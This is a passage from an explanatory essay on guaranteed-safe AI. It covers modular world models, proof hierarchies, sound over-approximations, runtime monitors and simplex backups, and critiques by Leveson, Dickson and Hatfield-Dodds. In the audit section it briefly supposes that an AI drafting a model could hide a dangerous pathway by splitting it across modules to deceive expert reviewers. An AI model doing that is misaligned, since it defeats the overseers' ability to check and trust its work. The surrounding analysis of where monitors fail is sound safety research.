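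All of these experiments used video games whose objects the software could list exactly. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which presents another system for building world models, says PoE-World and OneLife have not been tested in complex environments with chance events, although Khan and colleagues consider their survival game such an environment. None of this work has produced a modular model of a power grid with proofs about how the modules combine.

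### Guarantees that start with the hardware

The most ambitious modular proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), describes a hierarchy in which each layer works only with components that have proofs. At the bottom is provably compliant hardware, such as a chip that runs only software with a valid proof that it meets the chip's specification. The software above it consists of packages and functions with their own proofs. Secure hardware also checks "provable contracts", which set conditions for physical actions such as launching a drone or making DNA. Higher-level contracts control who may change those conditions.

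The proposal's example is a terrorist group that uses AI to create and spread a virus. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it is safe, chips would not run uncertified software, DNA synthesizers would reject the order, and drones would not fly. The attackers would have to defeat several layers, each of which engineers could inspect separately. But if the layers relied on the same definition of "safe for humans", a mistake in that definition could affect several of them.

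Tegmark and Omohundro also explain why dividing a proof helps an AI find it. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, searching for one 40-symbol proof covers about a trillion candidates, while searching for two 20-symbol proofs covers about two million. The saving depends on knowing a good intermediate statement, which an interface provides.

The hierarchy is a plan, and its lowest layer is the least developed. Software can treat a chip's guarantees like laws of physics only if the chip behaves as its model describes, and Rowhammer shows that it may not. The proposal lists several unsolved problems of this kind, including how to bound the error in describing a physical device as a computation and how to prove that sensors will detect tampering.

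### Accidents in which every part works

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that each meet their specifications. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, which was normal, and their sensors registered the jolt. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 meters above the surface.

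Tegmark and Omohundro praise the book and recommend its approach of modeling the whole system around a hazard. They also want verification to cover how infrastructure systems fit together, as well as each system separately. The natural reply to Leveson is that assume-guarantee reasoning can check interactions. If the specification for the lander's software had included the assumption that the sensors give no signal before touchdown, the leg module could not have guaranteed it, and the proof would have failed before launch.

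A second reply is that the main requirement in guaranteed-safe AI applies to the whole system. "No person is harmed" is a claim about what happens in the combined model, and proofs about the components establish it only if they can be combined into a proof about the whole. The slack calculation shows how a check of the whole system can reject one made entirely of acceptable parts.

Both replies work for interactions that the model includes. Leveson's objection remains strong for interactions it omits, including the sick repair crews, because the combined proof rests on an unstated assumption that the list of connections is complete. Past failures of verified software also clustered where the verified code interacted with something the proof didn't cover.

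Engineers can sometimes make the list of interactions complete by blocking all others. In the HACMS aircraft, the seL4 kernel isolated the camera software, so the designers did not have to imagine every way it could interfere. The epidemic and the grid can't be isolated from each other this way, because software can't stop a virus from infecting the crews who repair the grid.

Leveson's own method could help a team draft the list of connections. It starts from the accidents people want to prevent and works backward through the people, machines and instructions that could lead to them. The team could then use assume-guarantee proofs to check the connections it found. The method relies on the team's knowledge and imagination, so it doesn't guarantee a complete list either.

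### Who audits the division into modules

Somebody has to decide what the modules are and which quantities connect them. In the 2024 thesis, the drafting AI's tasks include proposing how to combine models and fill them with data. Research systems are also shifting this work to AI. According to Khan and colleagues, PoE-World used more than 30 prompts, each tailored to a game mechanism that people had identified beforehand. OneLife uses one general procedure and has the AI identify the mechanisms. In *CASSANDRA*, a language model helps work out which variables influence which.

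Separate audits cover the links between modules least. An epidemiologist can judge the epidemic module and a grid engineer the grid module, but neither is responsible for the link between illness and repairs. If the AI drew the boundary between the modules, nobody may have considered that link. An AI could also hide a dangerous pathway by splitting it between modules so that each half looks harmless to the expert who reviews it.

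Checking the division directly would mean reviewing every ordered pair of modules for ways one might affect the other outside the stated interfaces. With 50 modules, there are 2,450 pairs, which would take reviewers about 1,200 hours at half an hour per pair. With 200 modules, there are 39,800 pairs, which would take nearly 20,000 hours, more than twice the estimate for reading all 100,000 lines of the grid model once. Smaller modules are easier to audit, but they create more boundaries to check. These counts also leave out effects that occur only when three modules interact.

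Most pairs would be easy to dismiss, and AI systems could sort them. People could also ask several AI systems to independently divide the same subject into modules, then investigate every connection that only some of the results include. However, models trained on similar texts may all omit the same connection.

Accident reports are a more independent source. Reviewers could take a hundred past blackouts and check whether the combined model can represent each chain of events, from the first cause to the last outage. Any chain it cannot represent points to a missing variable or connection, wherever the AI drew the boundaries. This would test the division against real events, but it would do little to check connections that have not yet caused an accident.

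## Conservative models and runtime monitoring when the world model may be wrong

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, because physics, biology and human behavior are too hard to model accurately. Better audits would not answer this objection, since the auditors would not know the right model either.

One of Dickson's examples is a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson writes that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely how a new virus affects people. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need data on the body's starting state, and a map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.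 Existing proofs cover much less. Engineers verified that internal bugs would not crash the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself.

### A bound instead of a forecast

Ammann replied in 2025 that a guarantee needs an accurate model but not an exact one. In her example, the insulation on a power cable fails at 80 degrees Celsius. A forecast that the cable will reach 43 degrees is wrong if it reaches 44, but a model that only predicts a temperature below 50 is right in both cases and is enough to prove that the insulation will not fail.

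The second model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows at least everything the real system can do. A proof that covers every temperature below 50 degrees therefore covers the cable's actual temperature. If the cable reaches 52 degrees, the model is unsound and the proof no longer applies.

Ammann applies the same approach to the virus. She argues that researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and checking that no pair would let the virus in. They wouldn't need to simulate a body. She accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The test doesn't cover harm by other routes, such as inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson had mentioned.

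Human behavior can stay open too, like that of the pedestrian who may move in any way up to running speed. The set of behaviors that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind carries no probabilities. On the toy grid, the model might let households use any amount of power between 15 and 45 gigawatts, changing by at most 1 gigawatt a minute. If *B* is the set of demand patterns that fit those limits, the specification becomes:

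for every *b* in *B*: P( frequency leaves the band, given *b* ) < 10⁻⁴

The probability now covers only things like equipment failures, so nobody has to predict when people will switch on their kettles. If the modeler had given a nationwide surge a probability of 1 in 100,000, a controller could fail in every surge and still pass. Because the surge is in *B*, the controller has to cope with it however rare it is. Dalrymple points out in the 2024 thesis that some sets of possibilities have no associated probabilities, so a modeler who had to supply them would be making them up.

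### What a wide model costs

The more a model allows, the fewer useful actions a verifier can prove safe. Take the earlier grid, where losing 1 percent of capacity lowers the frequency by 0.05 hertz each second, and suppose that reserves take two seconds to respond. To stay above 49.5 hertz after a loss, the controller has to keep a margin beforehand:

| Largest sudden loss the model allows | Fall before reserves respond | Lowest frequency the controller may permit beforehand |
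|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 Hz | 49.6 Hz |
| 3% | 0.3 Hz | 49.8 Hz |
| 5% | 0.5 Hz | 50.0 Hz |
| 12% | 1.2 Hz | None within the band |

In the last row, no controller passes unless somebody builds faster reserves. A model that allowed every conceivable loss would be sound and useless.

But a bound like this can cover causes that nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over a model that lists causes one by one. If home solar panels supply 3 percent of capacity, a model that allows a sudden loss of 3 percent rules out the cheap controllers that let the frequency dip to 49.6 hertz, even if the engineers don't know that the panels disconnect at 49.7 hertz.

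Someone still has to establish that 3 percent is enough. A drafting AI might read ten years of records, find no sudden loss above 1 percent, and choose 1 percent as the limit, even though most of the panels were installed last year. The grid's safety would then depend on the AI's judgment about an unfamiliar situation, as it would with a forecast. The limit is easier to review, though, because reviewers can challenge a single number.

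A safety guarantee can still fail when a system keeps several candidate models. The system in *LBA-CBF* (2026) checks each action against a bank of models, and its guarantee holds only if at least one of them is no more optimistic than reality. Adding candidates makes this more likely, but each one adds restrictions on what the system may do.

For some uses, any bound wide enough to cover what might happen is too wide to be useful. For example, if a model allowed a reader to react to a message in any way, a verifier could not prove any message safe. Ammann agrees that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what particular individuals do. In his thesis, Dalrymple similarly looked for early applications with settled science, good measurements and little sensitivity to starting conditions. Dickson's objection is much weaker for applications within those limits, but the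 proposals have little answer to it elsewhere.

### Acting only while a backup can still recover

Since a bound may turn out to be too narrow, the proposals add protection during operation. It starts from the idea of a recoverable state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A car at distance *d* that can brake at rate *a* is recoverable only if its speed *v* satisfies:

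*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

In the simplex architecture, an advanced controller may act only while a simpler backup can still bring the system to safety. Engineers prove the backup safe in advance and leave the advanced controller unverified. Fighter jets use a similar system, with a human pilot in the advanced controller's place. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

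Ammann points to a variant in which even the backup can be unverified. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe how it works at each time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere the system can safely stay, such as parked at the roadside.
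3. A trusted checker uses the world model to work out every state the plan could lead to.
4. If all of them are safe, the system carries out the command and stores the rest of the plan.
5. If any is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system ignores the proposal and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan, so one is always available. In a simulation of 15 F-16s flown by neural networks, two aircraft collided without the checker. With it, all of them crossed paths and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

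These proofs are much easier to find than a proof about a year of operation, because each covers only one command and the recovery from it. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second, the compounding bound gives 99.6 percent confidence for an hour and 92 percent for a day. But 24 one-hour periods add up to a day, so short periods reduce the total risk only if each renewal includes a fresh check of the model.

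The safety theorem assumes that the checker has an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues consider this reasonable because conventional control theory assumes it too, but in guaranteed-safe AI this assumption is in dispute.

### When observations depart from the model

The system should also switch to the backup when the world no longer matches the model. Dalrymple's thesis proposes monitoring the quantities that a safety proof relies on. If the proof assumes that the grid never loses more than 1 percent of its capacity at once, software can measure each loss and hand control to the backup when one exceeds that limit.

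But the backup's own proof may rely on the same broken assumption. In their self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the backup weaker assumptions about its surroundings and fewer safety rules to meet. A power grid's backup might disconnect districts one after another as the frequency falls. This doesn't require knowing why the frequency is falling, but it might cut power to a hospital.

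Monitoring works best when an error is visible, develops gradually and does no permanent damage at first. If a power station responds a little more slowly each month, the monitor can detect the change while the backup still has plenty of margin, and engineers can then correct the model.

A safeguard can also tolerate some error in its own model. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test of a safety filter, which adjusts dangerous commands, in conditions with 30 percent less friction than the filter's learned model assumed. The planner was unsafe on 7 of 16 obstacle layouts alone and on 1 with the filter, though the sample is small (p = 0.07). The planner also reached its goal more often with the filter.

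Developers must decide how large a mismatch should trigger the backup. A monitor that checks the grid every second and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would interrupt the controller almost once a day on average. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary maneuver would probably lead pilots to switch the F-16 system off. The system's designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that it can hide declining safety. The paper adds that a common calibration method limits false alarms without guaranteeing that the monitor detects failures.

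### Errors that monitoring misses

A monitor can't respond to something it doesn't measure. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cites a general limit from control theory: no supervisor can meet a specification that demands conflicting decisions in situations it can't tell apart. For example, sensors that record only total demand can't reveal that a hospital has lost power. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states or future behavior, so software can't check them directly during operation. They would let AI draft monitors if something independent checks the drafts. That check matters most when the same AI wrote the world model, because it would probably monitor only the variables it had already treated as important.

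*Physical AI* (2026) notes that small tracking errors do not prove that a model is valid. For example, the grid model that omits the solar panels would give a monitor no warning before the first deep dip.

Sudden model errors leave too little time to prevent a failure after the monitor detects them. Suppose the model allows for a loss of at most 1 percent of the grid's capacity, and the verifier has approved a controller that lets the frequency dip to 49.6 hertz. At 49.7 hertz, the solar panels disconnect and the grid loses 3 percent of its capacity. The monitor detects this at once, but the frequency falls another 0.3 hertz, to 49.4, before the reserves respond. Engineers could correct the model before the next dip, but the grid has already violated the specification. Detection can't undo the harm when the first failure is irreversible, as with the release of a dangerous virus.

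The model of recovery may also be wrong. The F-16 system's standard maneuver is to level the wings and pull up. If a failed navigation unit gave the system the wrong direction for up, the maneuver could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers had to add checks for such failures. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that predictions become less reliable as a recovery takes longer.

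Learned fallbacks add another source of error. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) relies on a learned model and halts the robot when even the fallback action looks too uncertain. Halting may be fine for a robot moving blocks, but a power grid can't be halted safely.

### Would a real guarantee make monitoring pointless?

In a 2025 comment, Hatfield-Dodds rejected Ammann's reply. He called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations are both feasible and tight enough to prove anything useful. He thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if its supporters believed they had a guarantee.

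His first point is too strong for narrow physical systems. Grid operators already hold reserves against the sudden loss of a large power station, and such a bound still leaves a controller with workable options. But the bound is an engineering judgment about how bad things can get, and actual events may be worse. For open-ended uses, he seems right so far. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and Ammann's own list of unsuitable problems suggests that nobody knows.

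Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that GS AI is feasible, but cite the dangers of much more general AI to argue that it is important. This criticism is fair, because a verified grid controller would be valuable but would be weak evidence that the same method could contain an AI that is good at manipulating people. He asked for a demonstration project, which would at least show whether useful bounds exist in one domain.

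The second point would be correct if the guarantee were about the world. It is about a model, and monitoring tests whether the model still applies, so a developer can consistently want both. The two combine roughly as follows:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while the world stays within the model) + P(the world leaves the model, and the monitor or backup fails)

A proof can bound only the first term. Suppose it gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 for a year of operation, there is a 1 in 100 chance that during that year the world behaves in a way the model doesn't allow, and the monitor or backup fails in a tenth of such cases. The second term is then 1 in 1,000, and the total is 11 times the proved figure. Without monitoring or backup, the total could be as high as 101 times the proved figure. Monitoring can therefore reduce the risk a lot, but most of the remaining risk is in the second term. Developers have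 to estimate both of that term's factors from tests and experience.
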